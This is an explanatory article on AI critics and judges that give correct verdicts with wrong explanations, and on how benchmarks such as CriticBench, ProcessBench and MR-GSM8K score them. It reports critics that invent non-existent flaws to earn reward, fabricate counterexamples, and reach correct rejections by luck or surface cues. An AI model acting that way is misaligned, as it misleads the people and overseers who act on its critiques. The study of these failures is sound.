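# Correct verdicts with wrong explanations in model-written critiques

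## What a critique contains and what benchmarks score

A model-written critique is a large language model's assessment of a piece of work, such as a proof, a program, or an exam answer. The work may come from a person, another model, or the same model that writes the critique. Developers use critiques to grade models, to filter out bad answers before anyone sees them, and to train further models. A critique normally contains a verdict on whether the work is sound and an explanation of any flaws. The model that writes the critique, called the critic, can correctly reject a piece of work but give a false reason. Many benchmarks, the shared test sets researchers use to compare models, score only the verdict, so such a critic gets full marks.

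A grade-school word problem is enough to show this. Heather buys two packs of razors. A pack holds four razors and costs $4, the shop is giving away a second pack with every first, and she has a $2 coupon. How many cents does each razor cost? Google's PaLM-2-L model reasoned roughly as follows:

> Two packs of four make 8 razors.
> Two packs at $4, less the $2 coupon, come to $6.
> $6 / 8 = $0.75, so the answer is 75.

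*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) prints this solution with a critique, both generated by PaLM-2-L. According to the critique, the second pack was free, so Heather paid for only one pack, and each razor cost $2 / 8, or 25 cents. The critique's verdict is that the solution is incorrect.

Now suppose a second critic also judges the solution incorrect, but claims that the coupon should have come off each pack. On this account, the solution should have subtracted $4, and the razors cost 50 cents each. But Heather has only one coupon, and this critic has missed the free pack. Anyone who corrected the solution on this advice would still get the wrong price. A verdict-only score compares verdicts with labels and ignores the explanations, so both critiques earn a full point.

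### Verdict, place and explanation

A critique can also state where the flaw is, and it helps to distinguish this from the explanation. Both razor critiques give the same verdict and point to the second line of the solution, so they differ only in their explanations.

Some recent formats require the critic to fill in each part. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) has the critic quote the faulty passage word for word, explain in one field why the claim fails, and explain in another how the error breaks something the solution needs. In the razor example, the critic would quote the line that charges for two packs, explain that one pack is free, and state that the error makes the total $4 too high.

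The last field matters because a critic can find a real but harmless flaw. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts sorted the errors in model-written proofs into fatal ones, which invalidate the argument, and recoverable ones, such as slips of notation. A critic that rejects a broken proof because of a mistyped symbol has found a real error but has not explained why the proof fails. An explanation can therefore be wrong because the flaw it cites does not exist or because that flaw is not what makes the work fail.

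*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts an answer as correct unless a critic produces a witness of failure, meaning evidence that a verifier can confirm within a fixed budget. A rejection without a reason therefore doesn't count against an answer, and neither does the complaint about the coupon, provided the verifier works correctly.

### Four combinations

For a flawed piece of work, verdict and explanation can each be right or wrong:

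| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict** | Rejects the razor solution because the second pack was free | Rejects it because of the coupon |
| **Wrong verdict** | Notes that the second pack was free, then accepts the solution | Finds every step in order and accepts it |

A verdict-only score gives credit to every critique in the top row and to none in the bottom row. That is too much for the critic that blames the coupon and too little for the critic that notices the free pack but reaches the wrong verdict. *ScalePRM* (2025) includes instructions for a model that checks other models' critiques, and they list both mixed cases as faults: a correct label with an incorrect or incomplete mathematical explanation, and a final verdict that does not match the analysis before it. The way verdicts are collected can also produce the second fault. Luo and colleagues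 used a script that searched for a closing line in a fixed form and, in the rare cases where it found none, entered "correct". A critic that explained a flaw perfectly but left out the closing line would have been recorded as missing the flaw.

A critic that rejects sound work must be relying on an invented or harmless flaw, since there is no fatal one to find, and a verdict-only score already marks it wrong. But if the work is flawed, a critic can reject it because of an invented flaw and still be marked right. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes this case as a hazard in training, where a model that checks flawed proofs can earn full reward for giving the right score while "hallucinating non-existent issues".

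### The solver who is right for bad reasons

A similar mismatch can occur in the solution being critiqued, when the final answer is correct but the reasoning is wrong. In one multiple-choice problem, one machine makes a yo-yo every 6 minutes and another makes one every 9, and the task is to find how long they take to make ten between them. The answer is 36 minutes, option C. A model's solution works out 60 minutes for the first machine alone and 90 for the second, gives 120 minutes without justification, and then picks option C. A program that compares letters marks it correct. In *CriticBench*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and then a person review the solution, and changed its label to wrong.

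Solutions like this are common on hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked mathematicians with doctoral-level training to mark the first wrong step in solutions by twelve open models of that time. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems from GSM8K, compared with 51.8% on olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

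A solver's bad reasoning affects which label the work deserves, but a critic's bad reasoning undermines only the critique. For example, the yo-yo solution is flawed, and a critic could rightly reject it while falsely claiming that the machines' speeds are swapped. Lin and colleagues considered the solver's reasoning as well as its final answer when they labelled the work, but they scored the critique only on its final verdict.

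### Rates, and a warning about their names

Most scores for critics come from two rates. The rejection rate on flawed work, *R*, is the share of flawed items that the critic calls flawed. The false rejection rate, *F*, is the share of sound items that it calls flawed. A critic should have a high *R* and a low *F*. If a fraction *p* of the test items is flawed, then

accuracy = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*).

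Accuracy depends on the mix of items. With 90% flawed items, a critic that rejects everything unread scores 90%. Balanced F1 avoids this by taking the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed items and the accuracy on sound ones:

balanced F1 = 2 × *R* × (1 − *F*) / (*R* + 1 − *F*).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, and it is zero if either is zero. A critic that rejects everything has *R* = 1 and *F* = 1, so its balanced F1 is 0. Zheng and colleagues chose the measure because it penalises both a critic that rejects everything and one that accepts everything. In their version, a critic gets credit for a flawed item only if it also identifies the first wrong step, and *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) defines F1 the same way. The "F1" scores in two papers can therefore differ in whether the critic had to locate the error.

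Lin and colleagues used a third kind of F1, the ordinary classification score with "wrong" as the class to detect. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected items that are really flawed) and recall (which is *R*). In their test set, 51.63% of the items are flawed, so a critic that rejects everything would have a precision of 51.63%, a recall of 100%, and an F1 of about 68. Every model except GPT-4 scored lower than that when given worked examples. When asked for a verdict with no examples and no written analysis, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 scored 67.64. That score could reflect some real discrimination or a habit of rejecting nearly everything, and F1 alone doesn't show which.

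The words "positive" and "negative" are even easier to misread, because authors assign them in opposite ways. Lin and colleagues count a rejection as a positive. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a positive is agreement with the proposed answer, so a false negative is an objection to a correct answer. Kong and colleagues define the true positive rate as accuracy on valid proofs and the true negative rate as accuracy on invalid ones. They report that Claude Opus 4.8, judged on its verdicts alone, had a true positive rate of 96.4% and a true negative rate of 37.9%. It therefore accepted nearly all the valid proofs but caught fewer than half of the invalid ones. A reader who applied Lin and colleagues' definition to the 96.4% would wrongly conclude that the model caught nearly every invalid proof. Its balanced F1 was 54.4, well below the plain average of the two rates,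 which is about 67.

### Two benchmarks with one name

Two early benchmarks for critics are called CriticBench. In both, critics wrote analyses that did not count toward their critique scores.

Luo and colleagues, at Google Research and the University of California, San Diego, defined critique ability as the capacity to "identify flaws in model responses to queries". Their benchmark has 3,234 responses written by PaLM-2 models, half correct and half incorrect. The questions cover grade-school mathematics, Python programming and general knowledge that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. To make the test hard, they picked wrong answers that looked convincing. For mathematics they chose the wrong answer that the models gave most often, and for programming they chose code that passed most of its tests but failed at least one.

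For the mathematics items, Luo and colleagues told the critic to act as a grade-school teacher marking a student's work without an answer key. It was to check the reasoning and calculations, give constructive feedback and only then judge the answer. The prompt included five worked examples, each with an analysis and a closing line of judgement. Luo and colleagues ran every model eight times and averaged the accuracy of that closing line. They acknowledged that they did not score the analysis. They argued that the accuracy of the judgement could stand in for the quality of the analysis, because earlier studies had found that models which reason correctly also tend to reach correct final answers.

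Lin and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, built a broader version, with 3,825 items from 15 datasets. It covers mathematics, commonsense questions, symbolic puzzles, programming and what they call algorithmic tasks, such as counting objects. They tested 17 models. One of their prompts asked the critic to look for problems and finish with a verdict. Another asked for separate "analysis" and "verdict" fields. The critique score used the verdict in both cases, but the researchers also passed the critiques to a later stage, in which the model tried to correct the answer.

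Seven of the ten models tested with both prompts scored lower when they had to write the analysis. The lower scores do not establish that the models reasoned poorly, because the prompts also changed how readily they called answers wrong. Vicuna-13b, a small open model, called 22.04% of the answers wrong under the first prompt and only 4.8% under the second, although more than half were wrong. An F1 score that treats "wrong" as the class to detect falls steeply when a model rejects so few answers, regardless of the quality of its analyses.

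*CriticEval*, a third benchmark that was also originally called CriticBench, evaluates the text of critiques as well as numerical ratings. So even then, Lin and colleagues were choosing to score verdicts alone, and they defended that choice.

### The case for scoring verdicts alone

The limitations section of the Lin paper makes a serious case for scoring verdicts rather than explanations. To score an explanation, someone has to decide what makes it good, and the criteria that suit a proof do not suit a trivia answer or a sorting function. People's priorities also change, so nobody can write a complete and permanent list of criteria. A verdict means the same thing on every task, but a benchmark that scored explanations across 15 datasets would need many such lists, and its scores would not be comparable between tasks.

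Someone must also apply the criteria, and reliable human annotation is expensive. The cheap substitute at the time was GPT-4, which makes errors and has its own biases, and a benchmark that relies on GPT-4's judgement cannot test GPT-4 as a critic. Lin and colleagues add that, for reasoning tasks, a critic's most important function is to tell whether there is an error.

Labeling errors takes a lot of expert work even when the label is much simpler than a full explanation. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues needed only the number of the first wrong step. Three experts checked each solution, and up to two more joined when the first three disagreed. Even with reference solutions, the experts disagreed so often that the team discarded about 30% of the solutions.

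Some uses of critiques also depend only on the verdict. Luo and colleagues had each model generate 64 answers to each mathematics problem, drop those it judged incorrect, and take a majority vote among the rest. For PaLM-2 this raised accuracy from 91.3% to 92.7%. A false reason for dropping a bad answer does no harm here, because nobody reads it. False reasons do matter to a student with the razor problem or a programmer with a rejected patch, who has to act on what the critic wrote.

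The claim that verdicts can stand in for explanations looks much weaker. Luo and colleagues support it with studies of models that solve problems, then extend the result to models that critique. Even for solvers, the result does not hold on hard problems, where Zheng and colleagues found wrong steps behind half of the correct answers. It is probably less reliable for critics, because it is easier to guess one of two verdicts than a numerical answer. PaLM-2-L judged the programming items with 54.14% accuracy, barely better than chance, so its correct verdicts are little evidence of correct analysis. Kong and colleagues later found that, on advanced proofs, the models' average rejection rate for flawed work fell by 12.3 percentage points when the explanation also had to be correct.

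## How a verdict can be right when the explanation is wrong

A simple model of guessing shows how a critic can reach correct verdicts without finding the real flaws. Suppose that when the work is flawed, the critic finds the real flaw with probability *d* and rejects the work. If it misses the real flaw, it invents one with probability *g* and still rejects the work. Otherwise it accepts. When the work is sound, the critic invents a flaw and rejects the work with probability *g*.

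The false rejection rate is then simply *F* = *g*. The rejection rate on flawed work adds the invented flaws to the real finds:

*R* = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *g*.

Anyone who has the verdicts and the labels can measure *R* and *F*, and so can solve for the quantity that the verdicts hide:

*d* = (*R* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

Examiners correct multiple-choice scores for guessing in the same way.

If *d* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.3, the critic finds the real flaw in 40 out of 100 flawed items. Of the 60 flaws it misses, it rejects 18 items for an invented flaw and accepts the other 42. It therefore rejects 58 of the 100 items, and 18 of those rejections, or 31%, rest on an invented flaw. Solving for *d* from the rejection rate gives (0.58 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.4.

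The same habit of objecting accounts for a larger share of rejections on harder material. If *d* drops to 0.1 while *g* stays at 0.3, the critic still rejects 37% of flawed items, but 27 of every 37 rejections now rest on an invented flaw. Its rejection rate has fallen by about a third, even though its ability to find flaws has fallen by three quarters.

### What the model assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that the critic invents flaws equally often in flawed and in sound work. Flawed work may be longer, messier or about harder problems, and any of these could lead the critic to object more. Suppose the critic invents a flaw in half of the flawed items where it misses the real flaw, but in only 30% of sound items. If *d* is still 0.4, the critic rejects 70% of flawed work and the formula gives 0.57, which is far too high. The estimate can also be too low. Luo and colleagues picked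 wrong answers that looked convincing, and a critic might invent fewer flaws in those than in ordinary sound answers.

Pooling easy and hard items causes a similar error, even if the assumption holds within each group. Suppose half the items in a test set are easy, and on these the critic finds 80% of the flaws and invents none. On the hard half it finds nothing and invents a flaw 60% of the time. Its average rates of finding and inventing flaws are still 0.4 and 0.3, but it now invents flaws only on the hard items, where it misses all the real ones. It therefore rejects 70% of the flawed items, and the formula again gives 0.57 instead of 0.4. Calculating *d* separately for easy and hard items would avoid this, if someone can sort the items by difficulty.

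The model also assumes that a critic always rejects the work when it finds the real flaw. This assumption fails when a critic notices the free pack of razors but still accepts the solution, or when it mistakes a fatal error for a minor one. In those cases the formula understates how often the critic finds the flaw.

A critique can list one real flaw and two imaginary ones, but the model assumes that each critique either finds a real flaw or invents one. Whether a mixed critique counts as a correct explanation depends on the grading rules. An invented complaint can also match the real flaw by chance, which is more likely in a two-line solution than in a ten-page proof.

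Finally, the labels have to be right. If a "sound" proof contains an error that the annotators missed, a critic that finds it appears to be inventing a flaw, which raises *g* and lowers the estimate of *d*. If a correct solution is labeled "incorrect", a critic that rejects it matches the label, but any bug it names is imaginary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes such a case in BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming problems. The task asks for one value per day over a range of dates, including the start and end dates. The range from 1 to 10 January should give ten values, but the official test accepts only nine, so a program that returns ten is labeled "incorrect". The researchers had language models review all 1,140 tasks in the set, and the models flagged a quality problem in 646. Not all of those problems would reverse a label, but many involved instructions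 with two reasonable readings or tests that fail valid programs.

### Why the overstatement sits in the rejections

There are only two possible verdicts, but a critic can explain its verdict in many ways. On the razor problem, it could wrongly blame the coupon, the number of razors, the division or the conversion into cents and still give the right verdict. A critic that tossed a coin would get about half of its verdicts right, but it would be much less likely to guess that the second pack was free.

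An acceptance works differently because it names no flaw that anyone could check. A critic can certainly accept sound work after a careless reading, and its list of checks may be worthless. But its claim about the work, that nothing is wrong with it, is true. A joint score therefore leaves correct acceptances alone and removes only the rejections that rest on a false reason. Under the guessing model, it lowers the rejection rate on flawed work from *R* to *d*, and lowers accuracy by

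*p* × (1 − *d*) × *g*,

where *p* is again the share of flawed items. On a test set that is half flawed, the critic with *d* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.3 has an accuracy of 64% on its verdicts and 55% when the explanations must be right too.

### Test sets made mostly of flawed work

The mix of items also decides whether inventing flaws pays. Each increase in *g* wins the critic some extra flawed items, in proportion to *p* × (1 − *d*), and costs it some sound ones, in proportion to 1 − *p*. The gain outweighs the loss when

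*p* > 1 / (2 − *d*).

For a critic that finds 40% of real flaws, the threshold is 62.5%. If 80% of the items are flawed, inventing more flaws raises this critic's accuracy, from 52% when it never invents one to 60% at *g* = 0.3 and 80% when it rejects everything.

Some real test sets have been this lopsided. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a benchmark of 900 responses written by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B for three tasks: writing a mathematics problem to set requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a question has an answer. Experts marked whether each response contained an error and explained the errors they found. Between 62% and 81% of the responses were flawed, depending on the task and the model that wrote them.

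Kamoi and colleagues scored twelve models mainly by F1, with "error" as the class to detect. Their baseline was a critic that rejects responses at random, at the rate errors occur, so its F1 equals *p*, the share of flawed responses. Many of the models did worse than that. A critic that rejects everything would do better than the baseline, with an F1 of 2*p* / (1 + *p*), or between about 77% and 90% on these data. On five of the six combinations of task and response-writing model, none of the twelve models reached that level.

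The claim-checking scores on GPT-4's responses show how F1 can mislead in such a case. Llama 2 70B scored 69.9, and the January 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 20.8. Llama rejected 83.2% of the flawed responses, but only 62.4% of the responses it rejected were flawed. Since 62.9% of all the responses were flawed, its rejections were no more accurate than random ones. GPT-4 rejected just 11.9% of the flawed responses, but 95.0% of the responses it rejected were flawed. It was hardly a good critic either, because it missed most of the errors. But Llama ranks higher by F1, even though its rejections gave no information about which responses were flawed.

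Kamoi and colleagues also provide early evidence about explanations. They asked models for an explanation along with each verdict, then read and classified the outputs of five models on 20 of GPT-4's responses for each task. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave relatively good explanations, with more mistakes on the mathematics problems. The other three were open models, which the researchers chose because their verdict scores were fairly high. These models more often gave wrong explanations even when their verdicts were right, and they often found fault with correct responses. The sample was small, and the models are long outdated. The sample also mixed correct acceptances with correct rejections, so it can't give a rate for correct rejections alone. Still, it shows that a fairly high verdict score was not a reliable sign that a critic's explanations were good.

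### Guessing

Some rejections come from a general tendency to object. Kamoi and colleagues saw this when they changed their prompts without adding information about the response. Listing "error" before "no error" among the permitted answers raised the rejection rate on flawed work by 16.0% on average with one wording of the prompt and by 27.2% with another. Asking the model to detect errors, instead of asking whether the response was valid, raised it by 16.9%. These increases probably don't mean that the models became better at finding flaws. The effects varied a lot between models and were very small in the strongest ones.

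An invented flaw can look carefully reasoned. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a debate in which a critic traced a correct program by hand, pass by pass. The critic left out the line that lowers a counter at the end of each pass, so it concluded that the program would print −1 instead of the correct 3. When the model that had written the program pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. The program worked, so this was a false rejection. If the program had contained a bug somewhere else, the critic would have received full marks for the same faulty trace.

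Critics can invent plausible flaws more easily in some kinds of material than in others. In the debates about programs, critics rejected between 4% and 16% of the correct solutions, depending on the model. In debates about ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids, they rejected only 1% to 3%. The researchers say this is because a made-up rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples, while a false trace of a program convinces any reader who doesn't run the code.

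The same researchers looked at whether correct verdicts had any support. One model proposes a solution, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether it is correct. In some formats the judge also reads a critic's opinion. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, assessed programs that Qwen3.5-35B wrote for competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+. The researchers then had Claude Opus read the transcripts and fill in a fixed questionnaire about how the judge had reached its verdict. Claude Opus classed 30–75% of the judge's correct rejections as "lucky", depending on the format.

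"Lucky" here means that the judge rejected the program without doing the work that would justify it. A judge that writes only "incorrect" is therefore lucky even though it names no false flaw. The guessing formula, applied to this judge's overall error rates, predicts that only about a tenth of its correct rejections rest on invented flaws, so most of the "lucky" ones were probably not blind guesses. The judge may have copied a correct verdict from the critic without checking it. It did some checking of its own in 61–67% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 25–53% when there was one.

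The 30–75% range needs some caution because it comes from a sample of about 80 problems, and no person has checked the classification. The sample was chosen to give roughly 20 problems for each combination of verdict and label in the results of a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-35B. The researchers put more trust in the contrasts between judges. By the same questionnaire, Qwen3.5-35B did its own checking in 94–99% of its correct verdicts, so unsupported rejections seem to be a weakness of some judges rather than of the task.

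### Surface cues

A critic can also react to features that often accompany flaws but aren't flaws themselves. Clumsy wording, an unusual layout or an overlong argument may be more common in bad work. In code, some functions look dangerous whether or not the programmer has used them safely. A critic that reacts to such features will reject flawed work more often than sound work, so its verdicts will be better than chance even though it hasn't identified what is wrong.

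In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise what a text says about a given topic, predict whether a summary has a flaw, and write a critique of it. Their data included summaries by hired annotators. They suggested, but did not test, that a model might recognise an annotator's writing style and have learned that this person's summaries tend to have flaws. The model could then correctly predict a flaw without detecting one in the summary itself.

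The guessing formula cannot correct for a surface cue, because it subtracts only the objections that a critic raises equally often against flawed and sound work, and a surface cue makes those rates differ. The critic that invents flaws in 50% of the flawed items it misreads, but in only 30% of sound ones, could be relying on such a cue, and the formula would count the difference as real detection.

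### Explanations written after the verdict

A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so if the verdict comes first, the explanation has to fit it. Saunders and colleagues trained their model on examples that asked whether there were any critiques of an answer, gave the verdict, and then gave the critique. When they wanted a critique, they supplied the verdict "Yes" themselves, so the model had to find fault even with a perfect answer. They did this deliberately and used separate scores to decide when to ask for a critique and which critiques to keep. They also tried a different order on a reading-comprehension task and found that it made little difference, though they thought the best order might depend on the task.

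In one of their samples, a summary of a politician's views on human rights used the word "principals" where it should have said "principles". The model wrote five critiques of the summary, and all of them correctly identified this word as an error. Three gave the right correction, but the other two explained the error wrongly, one saying to add an "l" and the other an "a". Human reviewers accepted the three and rejected the two.

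Putting the explanation before the verdict removes the most obvious pressure, but a prompt can still demand evidence that the model doesn't have. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* instructed its judges to call a program incorrect only if they could give a specific input on which it fails. In one case, both the proposer and the critic had correctly described a working program. The judge overruled them, claiming that a bug would corrupt the end of a list, although the line just above the one it quoted prevents that. It then traced the same example twice and got two different wrong outputs.

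After seeing cases like this, the researchers suspected that requiring a counterexample encouraged the judge to make one up. They removed that instruction and three others that pressed the judge to be sceptical. When Qwen3.5-35B judged without a critic, this change raised its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and for incorrect programs, by about 8 points. For another judge, gpt-oss-20B, the shorter prompt lowered macro-F1 in every format, partly because the judge gave more verdicts in a form the software could not read. The counterexample instruction may well lead some models to invent counterexamples, but these results don't separate its effect from that of the other three, and removing it is not a general fix.

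### Detection without words

The last cause is that the critic detects a problem but can't put it into words, so it names a different one. People often have the same difficulty. Saunders and colleagues give the example that almost anyone can tell cats from dogs, but few could explain why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog.

To find out whether their models had this kind of knowledge, the researchers compared two ways of choosing between two answers that the model had written to the same question. In the first, which needs only a verdict, the model scored each answer for how likely it was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower score. In the second, the model had to state a flaw. It wrote a critique of each answer, a human reviewer judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less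 serious valid flaw. If scoring picks better answers than critiquing does, the model seems to respond to flaws that it doesn't express.

They ran the comparison on the summaries and on four artificial tasks, where a program could check both the answers and the critiques:

| Task | Which method chose better answers |
|---|---|
| Summarising what a text says about a topic | Scoring |
| Finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions | Scoring |
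| Adding two six-digit numbers | Critiquing |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | Critiquing |
| Answering reading-comprehension questions | Critiquing |

Saunders and colleagues found that, on the summaries, the gap in favour of scoring stayed about the same from the smallest of their five models to the largest. Larger models wrote better critiques but were also better at scoring. The researchers concluded that even large models may know about flaws that they do not or cannot put into words.

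The comparison is not quite even, as they point out. A human or a program checks each critique and throws out the invalid ones, so a model can gain by offering a complaint it has little confidence in, while scoring has no such check. This probably explains why models did better at critiquing on the simpler tasks, and it makes the opposite result on the summaries more striking. Part of the model's success at scoring summaries could come from recognising the annotators' styles rather than detecting flaws. The logic task is better evidence because no annotator's style is involved. A valid critique there only has to name one condition that the answer fails to satisfy, yet the models were still better at scoring.

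The number of critiques doesn't seem to account for the gap either. Reviewers who could see eight critiques of each summary instead of one chose better summaries, but apparently still not as good as those chosen by scoring. In another test, annotators wrote pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, and the model had to pick the honest one. It did this better by scoring each summary directly for flaws than by rating its own best critique, however many critiques it could choose from. These were models from 2022 that had learned only by imitating human examples, so the gap may be a different size in current models. The researchers also had to rely on human opinions of the summaries. Their reviewers found something to criticise in 54% of the model-written summaries without help, and in 78% when they could see model-written critiques.

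A critic can also correctly judge an answer to be wrong without finding the mistake, by solving the task itself and getting a different result.

The guessing formula can underestimate the share of correct rejections that have wrong explanations, because *d* includes every real detection, whether or not the critic can explain it. The critic in the earlier example rejects 58 of 100 flawed items, 40 because it detected the real flaw and 18 because it invented one. If it senses a problem in 10 of those 40 but names the wrong one, then 28 of its 58 correct rejections, or 48%, have a wrong explanation. The formula would still give 31%, because the verdicts are the same.

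## Asking the critic where the error is

The easiest way to get more information than the verdict alone is to also ask the critic for the number of the first wrong step. An expert records the correct number once for each flawed solution, and a program can then compare it with any critic's answer without anyone reading the explanation. A critic that invents a flaw will usually name the wrong step and get no credit.

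### MR-GSM8K

*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark that scores the verdict, the location of the error and its cause. It has 2,999 solutions to grade-school problems, all written by MetaMath-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, and 1,571 of the solutions are flawed. Many of the problems come directly from GSM8K, and some ask for the solution as a short program. Others give the answer and ask for a missing number. For example, if Tom gets X car washes a month at $15 each and pays $720 a year, what is X?

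A solution with a wrong final answer automatically counted as flawed. If the answer was right, annotators read the reasoning and could still mark the solution as flawed. For every flawed solution, they recorded the first wrong step, the cause of the error and what the step should have been. Two annotators labeled each solution, and a supervisor reviewed their disagreements.

The critic has three tasks: to give a verdict, name the first wrong step and explain its cause. The cause earns credit only if the verdict and the step are both right. Zeng and colleagues combined the results into one number:

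MR-Score = *w*₁ × max(0, MCC) + *w*₂ × ACC_step + *w*₃ × ACC_reason.

ACC_step is the share of all flawed solutions for which the critic names the right step, and ACC_reason is the share for which it gets both the step and the cause right. MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the verdicts follow the labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)).

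Zeng and colleagues treat an acceptance as a positive. TP is the number of sound solutions accepted, TN the number of flawed ones rejected, FP the number of flawed ones accepted, and FN the number of sound ones rejected. MCC is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for a critic that rejects flawed and sound solutions at the same rate. They chose MCC because many models accepted or rejected nearly every solution.

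The weights were set by trial to spread the models' scores apart. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce the scores in the table below. With those weights, a critic that gave perfect verdicts but never located an error would score only 20 out of 100.

### From rejection to cause

These are results from 2024 for four models, with no worked examples in the prompt. All figures except the MR-Score are percentages.

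| Model | Flawed work rejected | Right step | Right step and cause | Sound work rejected | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.8 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 30.5 | 50.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 83.0 | 38.9 | 32.7 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93.8 | 30.6 | 20.3 | 83.7 | 22.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 98.3 | 29.1 | 15.0 | 96.8 | 17.2 |

Llama3-8B rejected flawed work at the highest rate but identified the fewest causes correctly. It rejected almost everything, and only 15% of its correct rejections identified the right step and cause. For GPT-4-Turbo, the best model in the test, the share was about half.

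The guessing formula overestimates how many flaws GPT-4-Turbo found. Using the model's two rejection rates, it gives *d* = (0.918 − 0.305) / 0.695, or 88%, but GPT-4-Turbo named the right step for only 49% of the flawed solutions. One likely reason is that GPT-4-Turbo could solve most grade-school problems itself, so it could reject a wrong answer without finding the mistake.

The scoring rule probably accounts for some of the gap too. A critic that describes the real error perfectly but places it in step 4 instead of step 3 gets no credit for either the step or the cause. The figures for the right cause therefore likely understate how often the explanation was right. They also depend on GPT-4-Turbo, which Zeng and colleagues used to grade the causes.

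Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with three worked examples in the prompt, two of sound solutions and one of a flawed solution. Most models then accepted more solutions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rejected 40.3% of sound solutions, down from 83.7%, and 65.7% of flawed ones, down from 93.8%. Claude 3 Haiku's rejection rate on flawed solutions fell from 51.7% to 8.1%. Changing the number of sound examples among the three also shifted the verdicts, though Llama3-8B and another small model moved in the opposite direction to Llama3-70B.

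The examples improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts but made its explanations correct less often. Its MCC rose from 16.2 to 25.5 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), while the share of flawed solutions for which it identified the right step and cause fell from 20.3% to 13.0%. Anyone comparing the two prompts on verdicts alone would have chosen the one that produced fewer correct explanations.

### ProcessBench

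*ProcessBench*, by Zheng and colleagues, tests whether a critic can locate an error, without requiring it to identify the cause. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions to problems of up to olympiad level, 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The critic gives the number of the first wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if it finds none.

In one problem, the task is to find a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. Step 1 of the solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Step 2 uses cos θ = cos (180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, so the final answer is 28 instead of 152. The error is labeled as step 2, and a critic that answers "2" gets full credit.

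Zheng and colleagues asked only for the first error because later steps are hard to judge. If a solution finds *x* = 2 when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still give wrong results. The labels are still less certain on harder problems. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the benchmark, the first three experts agreed on the label for only 47.8% of the flawed ones, compared with 80.1% of the sound ones.

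When ProcessBench was released in 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini had the best average F1, at 87.9. The open model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. All the stronger models scored lower on harder problems. GPT-4o, for instance, fell from 79.2 on GSM8K to 53.5 on Omni-MATH.

More recent results are narrower. In September 2026, *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* reported scores for four open models on the GSM8K part alone. The best combination of model and checking method, which used DeepSeek-V3.2, works out to an F1 of about 87, below the 93.2 that o1-mini scored on the same problems in 2024. None of the four models is among the strongest of 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how well the best current critics would do.

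A low score for flawed work on *ProcessBench* can mean that the critic accepted the solutions or that it rejected them but blamed the wrong step. The published figures don't separate these cases, but the score for sound work sometimes helps distinguish them. On Omni-MATH, Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 0.8% of the sound solutions and named the right step in 32.0% of the flawed ones. If it rejected flawed work as often as sound work, about two thirds of its correct rejections named the wrong step.

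Critics will locate some errors by luck, because many solutions have only a few steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimates that guessing from position alone would find the first wrong step in 19–23% of flawed *ProcessBench* solutions, depending on the source. Two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, did much better than guessing on GSM8K, with 52.0% and 48.5%. On Omni-MATH they reached only 33.0% and 32.0%, where guessing would get 22.5%.

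### Errors in long reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, which are harder to check than a tidy solution. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li et al., 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 such chains by QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on tasks in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The chains average more than 150 steps, so the researchers had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, about 16 per chain. Annotators with postgraduate degrees then marked which sections contained errors, explained each error and corrected it.

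In one chain, the task is to find the probability that a triangle exists with sides 1, *x* and *y*, where *x* and *y* are random numbers between 0 and 3. The model correctly lists the three conditions for a triangle, but in the fourth section it takes *x* + *y* > 1 to be always true and drops it. That condition fails if, for example, both numbers are 0.3, so the annotators marked the fourth section as wrong.

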